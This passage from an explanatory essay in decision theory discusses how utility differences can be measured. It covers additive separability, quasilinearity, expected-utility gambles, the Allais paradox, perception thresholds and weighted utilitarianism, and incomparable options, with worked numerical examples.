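Number the three lowest levels of each ability 1, 2 and 3, and write i for the utility of intelligence and p for that of handling people. Suppose an employer prefers a candidate rated 1 for intelligence and 2 for handling people to one with those ratings reversed. She also prefers a candidate rated 2 for intelligence and 3 for handling people to one with those ratings reversed. Then

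i₁ + p₂ > i₂ + p₁

i₂ + p₃ > i₃ + p₂.

Adding the inequalities and cancelling i₂ and p₂ gives i₁ + p₃ > i₃ + p₁. She must therefore prefer a candidate rated 1 for intelligence and 3 for handling people to one with the reverse ratings. Transitivity does not imply this, so her choice tests the additive model. The test is incomplete when the list of options is finite, because choices can satisfy double cancellation and still fit no additive utility function. Adams and Fagot therefore give a procedure for deciding whether any finite set of observed choices fits one.

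With three or more features, the usual test is simpler. The person's ranking of combinations of some features must not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If the graduate's jobs also differed in commuting time, she would have to trade salary for holiday on the same terms whether her commute was long or short.

### When the features interact

Salary and holiday may well fail the test, because a long holiday is worth more to someone who can afford to travel. Suppose the graduate gives the same first three answers but regards £36,000 with 31 days as equal to £46,000 with 25 days, whereas additive separability requires £44,000.

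If the rod is the increase from 20 to 25 days, the rise from £36,000 to £44,000 adds as much utility as the rise from £30,000 to £36,000. If the rod is the increase from 25 to 31 days, the rise from £36,000 to £46,000 adds as much utility as the rise from £30,000 to £36,000. The two results cannot both be right, because she prefers more salary to less. An analyst who used only one rod would still get a complete and plausible scale of utilities, and could not tell from it that the other rod would have given a different scale.

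It therefore matters how thoroughly an additive scale has been tested. Fishburn treats transitivity as a common-sense guide to making decisions, but additivity as a simplifying assumption whose credibility analysts should check in each setting. People had already used additive utilities to choose corporate strategies, evaluate product defects and assign electronic equipment to ships. In such applications, the analyst can sometimes redefine the features so that they interact less, for example by treating holiday and the money to spend on it as one feature.

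### Money as the measuring rod

Economists often use money as the measuring rod, which requires a stronger assumption called quasilinearity. A person's utility is then v(x) + m, where m is the money she has and v(x) is the utility of everything else. If she would pay at most £50 to have x instead of y, then v(x) − v(y) = 50, so willingness to pay measures utility differences in pounds.

Quasilinearity means that another pound always adds the same utility, however much money or anything else she has. Her choices can be used to test this assumption, because if it holds and she is indifferent between keeping an hour of free time and giving it up for £20, she must still be indifferent at £20 after winning £10,000. Under quasilinearity, losing the hour would lower her utility by exactly twice as much as a £10 bonus would raise it, whereas additive separability alone implies only that it would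 lower it by more.

The graduate's original answers violate quasilinearity. She wanted £6,000 in exchange for five days when the alternative paid £30,000, so she should have wanted £6,000 again when it paid £36,000, but she wanted £8,000. Measured in money, the five days seem to have become more valuable, whereas measured against the five days, money becomes less valuable as her salary rises. Her answers are compatible with additive separability, but only the second description lets a single additive scale cover both choices. Quasilinearity is more plausible for sums that are small relative to a person's income, because paying them hardly changes the person's circumstances.

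Suppes and Winet use money in a way that requires less. In their example, Jones owns goods y and v, and can pay to replace y with x and v with u. If he would pay at least as much for the first replacement as for the second, they infer that the utility difference between x and y is at least as large as that between u and v. They anticipate the objection that this measures utility in money, and reply that the amount he would pay need only increase with the utility difference, not be proportional to it.

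Given additive separability, the order of Jones's payments gives the order of the utility differences. He considers both payments from the same initial sum, so he loses more utility by making the larger one, even if the marginal utility of money is diminishing. But a payment of £200 need not indicate twice the utility difference of a payment of £100. Hours of work could be used instead of money.

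Baccelli and Mongin note that the scheme adds money to the original options, which become combinations of goods and money. The person's preferences over these combinations must be separable. Separability would fail if, say, x were a car and Jones needed the money for petrol. The preferences must also be continuous, so that some sum of money exactly makes up for each difference.

### Cardinal only in a chosen form

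Even when every hexagon closes, the ranking does not have to be represented by a sum. Suppose we replace each number n in the graduate's additive utilities by 2ⁿ, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The transformation is increasing, so it leaves every choice the same. But with 20 days' holiday, the three salaries now have utilities of 1, 2 and 4. The rise from £30,000 to £36,000 adds 1 and the rise from £36,000 to £44,000 adds 2. The differences are no longer equal, but the ratios are, because each rise doubles her utility.

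The functions ln(xy) and xy for apples and pears are related in the same way. The first is the sum ln x + ln y, and the second is its exponential, so they represent the same ranking. Additive separability is therefore a property of the ranking. It means that some additive function represents the ranking, even though many non-additive functions do too.

Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function absolutely cardinal if only positive affine transformations of it are permissible, and relatively cardinal if this is true only as long as utility keeps a chosen form. The graduate's utilities are relatively cardinal. If her total utility must be the sum of her utilities for salary and holiday, we can choose only a zero for each and a common unit. Without that requirement, any increasing transformation of her total utility is permissible.

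Ranking transitions directly does not avoid this. If u represents someone's ranking of transitions by differences, let U be the exponential of u. Then

u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z) exactly when U(w)/U(x) ≥ U(y)/U(z),

so U represents the same ranking by ratios. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that decision theory will ever produce an absolutely cardinal utility, but they deny that this matters much, because a relatively cardinal function can still represent how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

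Their defence works better for ranked transitions than for chained indifferences. Someone who judges one change to be a greater improvement than another has compared their strength, and the comparison is the same whether a theorist writes it with differences or ratios. The graduate, however, has only ranked jobs. Each of the two rises makes up for the loss of the same five days, whatever function represents her ranking. To conclude that the rises are equally strong improvements, we must also assume that the strength of her preferences follows the additive form, and none of her choices shows that it does.

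Adams and Fagot also note that their utility scale rests on different data and assumptions from other utility scales, so experiments are needed to find out whether the scales agree. Other psychologists had derived utilities from people's reports of how difficult they found various choices, or from choices between gambles.

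## Indifference between gambles

The utility scale that economists came to use most is based on choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof in the second edition (1947). They showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, she chooses as though she were maximising the average of a cardinal utility.

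### The axioms and the theorem

In this theory a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. A common modern version of the theorem places three conditions on a person's ranking of lotteries:

- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
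- Independence: if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, she also prefers any given chance of p to the same chance of q, provided that the remaining probability leads to the same thing in both cases.

The theory also treats a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries as identical to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, so it leaves out any pleasure in suspense. Most people prefer a pound to a penny and a penny to death, but some would violate continuity by refusing to swap the penny for any gamble between a pound and death, however small the chance of death.

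A ranking satisfies the three conditions exactly when there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Any other function that represents her ranking by expected utility is a positive affine transformation of u.

The woman in our earlier example prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home. We can assign a utility of 1 to the sea and 0 to home. The axioms imply that exactly one gamble between the sea and home is as good to her as the mountains. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the sea, the mountains have a utility of 0.6, and by independence we can replace them with the gamble wherever they appear as a prize. A lottery with a half chance of the mountains, a quarter chance of the sea and a quarter chance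 of home is therefore as good to her as a 55% chance of the sea and a 45% chance of home, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.55. Every lottery over the three destinations reduces in this way to some chance of the sea, which equals its expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the greater chance.

Positive affine transformations preserve ratios of differences, so the utility gap from home to the mountains is 60% of the gap from home to the sea on every expected-utility scale. Her ranking of lotteries therefore implies that the gap from home to the mountains is one and a half times the gap from the mountains to the sea, whereas her ranking of the three destinations alone did not determine which was larger.

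### Even chances

Suppose a man is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. By the theorem,

u(40) = ½u(0) + ½u(100).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(40) − u(0) = u(100) − u(40).

On this scale, the first £40 adds as much utility as the next £60.

The same method applies to the employee who would give up an hour of free time for £20. Her answer does not establish whether losing the hour unpaid would lower her utility by more than a £20 bonus would raise it. If she is also indifferent between her present arrangement and an even chance of the unpaid loss or the bonus, the two changes in utility are equal in size. If she refuses the gamble, the loss is larger. She has to be asked about the gamble separately, because her original answer does not determine her reply.

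More generally, for any four outcomes w, x, y and z,

½u(w) + ½u(z) ≥ ½u(y) + ½u(x) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

A preference between two even-chance gambles therefore always translates into a utility-difference comparison. The algebra is the same as in Davidson's reading of the housewife's trades, which assumed that her appliances did not interact. That assumption is easier to defend here. A toaster is worth less to someone who also owns an electric broiler, but someone who will receive a toaster if a coin lands heads and a broiler if it lands tails will never own both. Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* that Samuelson, at first a severe critic of expected utility, eventually defended independence on this ground. The resulting utility is still only relatively cardinal, like the graduate's.

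Applying the method to real people requires an event that they regard as an even chance and have no feelings about. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a test in which a person gets one prize if the event happens and another if it does not. She must not care if the prizes are swapped, whatever they are. Baccelli and Mongin describe how Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for such an event in the 1950s. Their subjects had preferences between heads and tails, and between odd and even numbers on a die, so the experimenters finally used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. With this they measured the utility of gains and losses of a few cents, but Suppes later acknowledged that the data did not settle whether the theory was correct.

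### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

In 1957, Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa rejected the inference that the man wants the step from nothing to £40 exactly as strongly as the step from £40 to £100, and Baccelli and Mongin endorse their argument. They argued that a feature of a utility scale has only the meaning it gets from the axioms behind the scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about how a person ranks lotteries, and they include no condition on whether one preference is stronger than another. They do restrict her attitudes to risk. Independence, for example, requires her to have the same attitude whatever else a lottery contains. The utility differences may therefore reflect her attitude to risk, and reading them as strengths of preference requires another premise.

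Luce and Raiffa imagined a man who dislikes gambling so much that he would pay $9 to escape an even chance of losing $10 or nothing. If losing nothing has a utility of 1 and losing $10 has a utility of 0, then losing $9 has a utility of ½. They were unwilling to infer that he would enjoy going from a $10 loss to a $9 loss as much as going from a $9 loss to no loss.

Suppose Carla and Dev feel the same way about money, and each extra pound matters as much to them as the last. Carla is indifferent between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100 or £0. Dev is more cautious and is indifferent between that gamble and a sure £40. If £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1, then £40 has a utility of 0.4 for Carla and 0.5 for Dev. On Dev's scale, the step from £0 to £40 equals the step from £40 to £100, although the second step matters to him 1.5 times as much.

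Another person, Esther, is not cautious in Dev's way but cares less and less about each extra pound. She could make the same choice as Dev between every pair of gambles. No experiment with gambles alone could then tell them apart, because their choices would give them the same utility function. Utility differences do match strengths of preference for Carla and Esther, but someone who saw only their choices could not know this.

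The economist John Harsanyi, whose later theorem about groups uses this kind of utility, resisted the separation. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), he argued that the cardinal utilities of welfare economics and of risk-taking rest on the same principle, and he attributed differences between them to circumstances, such as the irrationality of gamblers. His view has some plausibility, because someone who gives up a sure £40 for an even chance of £100 risks losing £40 to gain £60, and she would naturally consider how much each amount matters to her. But a defender of this view has to say either that Dev's caution is a mistake or that it shows later pounds matter less to him than he believes, and the axioms imply neither.

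The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents von Neumann's construction as a way to measure or define utility. Using it as a definition would avoid the problem, because we would no longer need to ask whether a person's choices between gambles reveal her true utility. But utility defined this way does not measure Dev's feelings about money.

### The missing premise

The further premise is that whenever an outcome is as good as an even chance of two others, it lies halfway between them in strength of preference. In *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, Bouyssou and Vansnick compare a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u with a function v that represents the strength of a person's preferences among outcomes when no risk is involved. They assume that every lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome, which is a mild assumption when the prizes are sums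 of money. Under this assumption, u and v are the same up to a positive affine transformation if and only if the further premise holds.

If the condition holds, the two scales agree on every midpoint, and repeated halving extends the agreement to every other point. Dev violates the condition. He is indifferent between £40 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, but his strength of preference puts £50 halfway between £100 and nothing.

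If there are only a few possible outcomes, none of them may be exactly as good as an even chance of two others, and the condition then has nothing to apply to. Bouyssou and Vansnick therefore give a more demanding condition for such cases. For any outcomes w, x, y and z, the person must prefer an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x exactly when moving from x to w is a greater improvement than moving from z to y.

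The French economist Maurice Allais thought that he could reach the same result from a condition that looks weaker. Suppose that every outcome of a gamble improves by the same amount in strength of preference. The sure outcome that is as good as the gamble should then improve by that amount too. Allais claimed that this forces u and v to coincide. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that it also allows

u = −a·exp(−γv) + b,

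where a and γ are positive, as well as a corresponding form for people who like risk. Dev could have a utility function of this kind. If £10 is added to every outcome, he will regard £50 as equal to an even chance of £10 or £110, just as Allais's condition requires, and he will still be more cautious than Carla.

Researchers have also measured both functions in the same people. Most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between the two functions, which subjects attributed to features specific to risky situations. In one study, an exponential formula linked the functions for many subjects. But another found that u and v differed about as much as two versions of u obtained by different methods of questioning. Bouyssou and Vansnick therefore draw no firm conclusion about whether the functions really differ. They suspect that people partly form their preferences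 while answering the questions meant to measure them.

### The dispute over the word "cardinal"

Economists who had only recently given up cardinal utility were puzzled to see it return. Many supporters of expected utility at first took its utility function to be the old cardinal one, which measured how much more satisfaction one thing gives than another. Bouyssou and Vansnick suggest that the similar shapes of the two functions encouraged this view. Economists had traditionally assumed that the marginal utility of money diminishes, and generally assumed that people are averse to risk. Either assumption makes the graph of utility against money flatten as money increases.

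Daniel Ellsberg separated the two ideas in his 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. The older writers meant a comparison of satisfactions, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between risky prospects, and the two procedures can give different results for the same person. In 1958 William Baumol called von Neumann and Morgenstern's function "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". The phrase fits because u is relatively cardinal but serves only to represent a ranking of lotteries.

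Baccelli and Mongin find mistakes on every side of the dispute. Economists who thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the old cardinal utility overlooked that the new function came from a theorem about preferences. Some who thought it was a new kind of cardinal utility wrongly supposed that its uniqueness was unconditional. Those who said it was merely ordinal missed that u is much more tightly constrained than an arbitrary ordinal function.

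Allais turned the confusion into a dilemma at a conference in Paris in 1952. If u measures felt satisfaction, expected utility theory allows people to care about the average satisfaction a gamble offers, but not about how widely the possible levels are spread. He thought this far too restrictive. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading supporter of the theory, replied that he doubted satisfaction could be usefully measured apart from risk. Others replied that u is a different function, which already includes a person's attitude to that spread. This answers Allais's criticism, but it means that differences in u are not simply differences in satisfaction.

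A critic took the arbitrary zero and unit of u as a sign that it measures no underlying quantity. In *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, the economist David Friedman replies that the zero and unit of temperature scales are arbitrary too. He is right that this is no evidence against an underlying quantity, but it is no evidence for one either. Nor does it establish which quantity a scale measures, since Dev's scale and Carla's are equally unique. According to Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, scholars have reached no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

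### When independence fails

Everything so far has assumed that people satisfy the axioms, but Allais also devised a pair of choices in which many people violate them. Each of the four gambles has 100 equally likely tickets, so we can describe it by the prize, in millions, for each ticket.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
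| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

According to the textbook extract *The Allais paradox*, many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so independence requires a person to ignore those tickets when choosing within each pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

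The conflict can also be stated in utility differences. If someone prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

which rearranges to

u(1) − u(0) > 10[u(5) − u(1)].

The first million must add more than ten times as much utility as the next four million. If she prefers D to C, the same steps show it must add less than ten times as much. No utility function can satisfy both requirements, so the inferred relative size of the two utility differences depends on which pair of gambles the experimenter uses.

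Savage himself made the inconsistent choices at first. When he saw the conflict, he changed one of them, because he regarded the axioms as a guide to what he should choose. Someone else might stand by both choices, on the grounds that winning nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain. If we treat this disappointment as part of the outcome, her choices may be consistent. But winning nothing in B is then a different outcome from winning nothing in D, so the two choices no longer measure the same utility differences.

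Another response is to weaken the theory. In *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, Luce calls the assumption that people are indifferent between formally equivalent gambles the least plausible and least studied of the four principles behind expected utility. When he relaxes it, the value of a gamble is still a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, but the weights depend on more than the chance event. In some versions, they also depend on whether an outcome is the gamble's better or worse one.

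Weighting outcomes differently from their probabilities undermines the even-chance argument. Suppose a man gives the better outcome of an even-chance gamble a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the worse outcome a weight of 0.6. If he is indifferent between a sure £40 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, then £40 is 0.4 of the way up his utility scale from nothing to £100. His utility can therefore be proportional to money, and the steps from nothing to £40 and from £40 to £100 are unequal.

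*Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati 2017) describes how confidence in utility measurements based on expected utility theory gave way to scepticism from the mid-1970s. Friedman grants that everyday experience contradicts the axioms, but replies that expected utility still predicts choices between uncertain outcomes to some extent, whereas an ordinal utility for the outcomes alone predicts none of them. That is a good reason to use the theory for prediction, but a theory that predicts choices only roughly may still get a particular comparison of utility differences wrong.

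Some comparisons survive even when the weights are unknown. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a method in 1996 that chains indifferences between gambles, much as the graduate's answers chained salaries. Suppose a woman is indifferent between an even chance of £120 or nothing and an even chance of £100 or £10. She is also indifferent between an even chance of £145 or nothing and an even chance of £120 or £10. If the better outcome always has the weight k and the worse outcome the weight 1 − k, then

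k[u(120) − u(100)] = (1 − k)[u(10) − u(0)] = k[u(145) − u(120)].

The rise from £100 to £120 therefore adds as much utility as the rise from £120 to £145, whatever k is. The £10 is the common measure for both rises, as the five days of holiday were for the graduate. The result depends on the weighted-average form, just as hers depended on additive separability.

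## Near-indifference: thresholds, wavering choices and incomparable options

The arguments so far assume that two options have exactly the same utility whenever a person is indifferent between them. But someone may also report indifference because she cannot detect the difference between the options, because she would choose one today and the other tomorrow, or because she has no way of comparing them. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure utility from undetectable differences and from wavering choices. If a person cannot compare the options, there may be no utilities to measure.

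### Too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the assumption that indifference is transitive. He imagined a man who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five cubes' worth. The man cannot tell any cup from the next, so he is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first. The economist W. E. Armstrong was among the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive, according to Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*.

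Psychologists had studied the limits of perception since Ernst Weber's work in 1834. For them, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can identify correctly with some chosen frequency, typically 75%. Luce built a similar limit into the theory of preference. In his model, a semiorder, a person has a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ, and she prefers x to y exactly when

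u(x) − u(y) > δ.

She is indifferent if the gap is no larger than δ, her just-noticeable difference in utility. Indifference then implies that the gap is small, but not that it is zero. The employee's indifference between an hour of free time and £20 would show only that the two arrangements differ in utility by at most δ, and she might also have been indifferent at £19.50.

If someone with preferences of this kind prefers w to x and x to y, then w and y are more than two thresholds apart, so no other option can be within one threshold of both. For any other option z, she must therefore prefer w to z or z to y. Suzuki sets out a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes in which this is one of three conditions. The others are that nobody prefers an option to itself, and that someone who prefers w to x and y to z must also prefer w to z or y to x. For a finite set of options, preferences satisfy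 all three conditions exactly when a utility function and a fixed threshold can represent them.

### Counting the steps

Weber found that the just-noticeable increase is roughly proportional to the amount already present. Suppose the man can taste extra sugar only when it exceeds 25% of what is already in the cup. Starting from one cube, the thresholds fall at about 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44 cubes. Going from one cube to two therefore takes just over three steps, while going from four to five takes one. Neither gap contains the other, so we could not tell from his ranking of the cups which was larger. But any continuous utility function that represents his preferences with the threshold δ must agree with these counts.

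One such function falls in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of sugar. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) point out in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that if someone obeys Weber's law and wants more of a good, their utility rises with the logarithm of its quantity, as Bernoulli's utility of wealth does.

Argenziano and Gilboa describe the resulting scale as almost unique. If we keep the threshold at δ, a relabelling f must satisfy

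f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ

for every utility level a, but it can stretch and compress the scale freely within a step. A gap of 2.9 steps will always be smaller than one of 3.1, since one is below three steps and the other is above. But a gap of 3.2 steps may become larger than one of 3.8.

So this method gives little information about the margin. Marginal utility is a slope within a step, and a permissible f can give that slope any positive value at a chosen point. Two marginal utilities have a fixed ratio only if their options are equally good or a whole number of steps apart, because only then must f have the same slope at both levels.

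Like the ranking of transitions, the count requires many intermediate options. Suppose the woman choosing a holiday compares only home, the mountains and the sea, and notices every difference. With a threshold of 1, her choices fit utilities of 0, 2 and 100 respectively, but they also fit 0, 98 and 100.

With enough options, an observer can tell whether two that seem the same are exactly equivalent. Argenziano and Gilboa count two options as equivalent if they compare in the same way with every third option. The man cannot tell a cup with 1 cube of sugar from a cup with 1.01 cubes, but the two are not equivalent, because they compare differently with a cup with 1.255 cubes. He prefers the 1-cube cup to this third cup, which contains 25.5% more sugar, but he is indifferent between the 1.01-cube cup and the third, because the increase is only about 24%.

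The number of steps may not measure how much he cares. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that if he had a kitchen scale, he could act on a perfectly transitive preference for less sugar. The steps would then disappear, although his taste in coffee would be the same. To treat steps as a measure of strength of preference, we have to assume that every just-noticeable difference matters equally to him.

The psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which follows from Weber's law if every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. According to Argenziano and Gilboa, psychologists now think Stevens's law describes felt intensity better, although Weber's law is probably still the best first approximation to what people can tell apart. If so, equally detectable differences do not generally feel equally large.

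### One step for each person

Even so, several economists have used the steps to compare gains and losses between people. In 1881 Edgeworth wrote: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." In 1952 the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz proposed ranking social outcomes by counting how many distinguishable levels each person moves up or down, giving every level equal weight.

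In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived Edgeworth's rule from a condition about majorities. If nobody prefers y to x, and at least half the population prefers x to y, then x is socially better. (The condition is slightly more complicated for an odd number of people.) Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben. If a change raises Ana's utility by slightly more than one step and lowers Ben's by one step, she notices her gain and he does not notice his loss, so the condition favours the change. The same is true with their roles reversed. If social welfare varies continuously with their utilities, a one-step gain for either of them must exactly offset a one-step loss for the other.

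Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same conclusion without counting people. They assume that each person's preferences over her own goods form a semiorder, with a continuous utility that has no upper or lower limit. Society's preferences over distributions of goods also form a semiorder, with a threshold δ₀ and a continuous utility u₀. Their main condition, Consistency, requires that when two distributions differ only in one person's goods, society prefers one to the other exactly when that person does.

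Suppose Ana's goods improve by exactly one of her steps while Ben's stay the same. She is still indifferent, so society must be too, but with any further improvement both must prefer the change. Her step therefore raises u₀ by exactly δ₀. The same argument applies to Ben, and in each case it makes no difference what the other person has. For distributions that are a whole number of steps apart for everyone, social utility must therefore be

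u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ,

where c is a constant. Between these distributions, Consistency requires only that social utility be continuous and rise with each person's utility. The weights convert each person's utility into steps. Argenziano and Gilboa call the result weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls his own unweighted because he measures everyone's utility in steps from the start. As Ng points out, the two rules are the same.

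Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that choice data are enough to make unit comparisons between people meaningful. Choices can be used to count how many steps Ana gains and how many Ben loses, but treating their steps as equally important is an ethical assumption. It comes from Consistency, which gives society the same threshold for changes to either person's goods. They acknowledge that this comparison is implicit in their condition. If society had an exact ranking instead of a semiorder, they would need to assume separately that it does not matter who receives a one-step gain.

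Ng adds that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing but their own private goods. If Ben envies Ana or breathes her cigarette smoke, society should not rely on her preferences alone, even when his goods stay the same. Ng therefore suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods. He also notes that market data are usually too coarse to reveal the steps, so economists may need experiments.

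Argenziano and Gilboa object to Ng's majority condition because, with two people, it would approve taking a cent from Ben and giving it to Ana if Ana noticed the gain and Ben did not notice the loss. They think such a transfer feels deceptive. Ng replies that their own rule favours it too. He is right that the transfer raises the total, since Ana gains at least one step and Ben loses only part of one.

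Their rule does fit some widely shared judgements. A starving person would notice what an extra ten cents could buy, while someone who already spends $500 a day might not notice an extra dollar, so moving money from rich to poor tends to add steps. In another of their examples, the only reserved parking space goes to Frank, who uses a wheelchair, rather than to his colleague Ted, who may not notice climbing the three stairs from the other spaces.

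In other cases the rule's result is less comfortable. Suppose a connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many more differences between them than the layperson does, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that this seems unfair because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, perhaps by drinking some. In a model with several periods, the rule might give the layperson some good wine now so that she would gain more steps from it later.

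Their answer explains how the best allocation might change over time, but not why a step should have the same value for everyone. If the layperson could never learn, the connoisseur would still get the better bottle. But someone who notices few differences between wines may enjoy every glass enormously, and a taster who has trained herself to detect faint faults may enjoy most wines less than before. Frank's case is convincing because the stairs are a burden to him. He would have no claim to the parking space if he were only more observant about stairs than Ted.

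A final difficulty is that the usual 75% threshold is a convention. Suppose Ana's chance of detecting a difference rises steeply once the difference reaches a certain size, while Ben's rises slowly. Moving the threshold to 90% would then lengthen his steps much more than hers and so reduce the weight the rule gives to his gains and losses.

### Wavering between options

We could avoid choosing a threshold by using the frequencies themselves. Suppose we offer someone the same two options on many occasions, and let p(w, x) be the proportion of occasions on which she chooses w over x. Baccelli and Mongin describe a line of research, which began around 1960, that treats these proportions as a guide to utility differences:

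p(w, x) ≥ p(y, z) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

If someone picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and apples over pears 60% of the time, the utility gap is larger between tea and coffee than between apples and pears. In a common special case, the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their utilities. Some theorists attribute the randomness to the act of choosing, and others to what determines the choice, such as preferences that vary from moment to moment.

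Savage sent Luce a counterexample in a letter. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a sophisticated bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he always chooses the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one. If choice frequencies measure utility differences, the first two differences are small and the third is large. This is impossible, because the third is the sum of the first two.

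If each slight leaning is 52%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the boy will choose the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one only about 54% of the time. A defender of the more general rule might reply that frequencies only have to rank the gaps by size, so a gap twice as large could produce a much higher frequency.

That reply fails if we add a bicycle of middling quality. Suppose the boy chooses the sophisticated bicycle over the middling one 90% of the time, and the middling one over the ordinary one 90% of the time. The utility gap between the sophisticated and ordinary bicycles is then the sum of two gaps that each correspond to a 90% choice rate. Going through the pony instead, the same gap is the sum of two gaps that each correspond to a 52% choice rate. Each of these should be smaller than the 90% gaps, so no utility function can give both sums the same total.

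These choices also contradict the threshold model. With the threshold at 75%, the boy noticeably prefers the sophisticated bicycle to the middling one and the middling one to the ordinary one. If his preferences formed a semiorder, he would then have to find the pony noticeably worse than the sophisticated bicycle or noticeably better than the ordinary one, but he does neither.

The natural explanation is that the boy's wavering depends on how hard the options are to compare as well as on how far apart they are in value. One bicycle is plainly a better version of the other, while a pony is a different kind of present. Luce and Suppes could not fully answer this objection, according to Baccelli and Mongin, who also raise a more general one. Theorists developed models of random choice for people who have no stable ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one, and it would be strange to credit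 such people with a consistent ranking of utility differences.

Frequencies may still be a reasonable guide when the options differ in only one respect, such as the amount of sugar in a cup of coffee. But we cannot assume that a scale measured on cups of coffee also applies to the choice between a pony and a bicycle.

### Options that resist comparison

The boy may have no preference between the pony and either bicycle. The small-improvement argument distinguishes this possibility from exact indifference. Suppose someone finds neither a nor b better, and a⁺ is a slightly improved version of a. If a and b had equal utility, a⁺ would be better than b. If she still finds neither a⁺ nor b better, a and b did not have equal utility.

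A colleague of the employee would certainly give up an hour of free time each week for more than £30 and would certainly refuse to for less than £12. Between those amounts, she cannot say whether she would accept. At £20, she finds neither keeping the hour nor giving it up better. She prefers £22 to £20, but raising the offer to £22 does not help her decide.

An undetectable difference could produce the same pattern. Suppose keeping the hour lies halfway between the two offers in utility, 0.6 of a step from each. The offers are then 1.2 steps apart, so she notices the improvement from £20 to £22 but cannot tell either offer from keeping the hour. A second noticeable improvement, however, would have to make her prefer the offer to keeping the hour. If she notices the improvement from £22 to £24 and still cannot choose between £24 and keeping the hour, no semiorder fits her preferences. We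 might say that her threshold is larger when the options are unlike each other, but then we could no longer use a fixed step to measure utility.

In *Marginal Utility Matters*, the economist Michael Mandler argues that this condition is common. He describes two people choosing a film, each of whom says "I am indifferent" and asks the other to decide. Exact indifference should be rare, because the combinations of goods that are exactly as good as a given one form a thin curve among the possible combinations. People who can't decide are much more common, so he concludes that most of them are unable to rank their options.

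Such people have a range of marginal values instead of an exact marginal rate of substitution. In Mandler's account, a person can have several reasonable rankings in mind and prefers one option to another only when all the rankings agree. Suppose the colleague has two rankings, one in which an hour is worth £12 and another in which it is worth £30. She will then demand at least £30 to give up an hour, but pay at most £12 to gain one.

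No utility function can represent her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When the employee was indifferent at £20, getting the hour back and getting £20 were equal improvements on having neither. For the colleague, £20 is the larger improvement in one of her rankings and the hour is the larger in the other. If we record her answer as indifference and restate it as an equality between the two improvements, the restatement is worse than uninformative, because it contradicts both rankings. The width of her band shows only how far apart her rankings are, not how strongly she feels.

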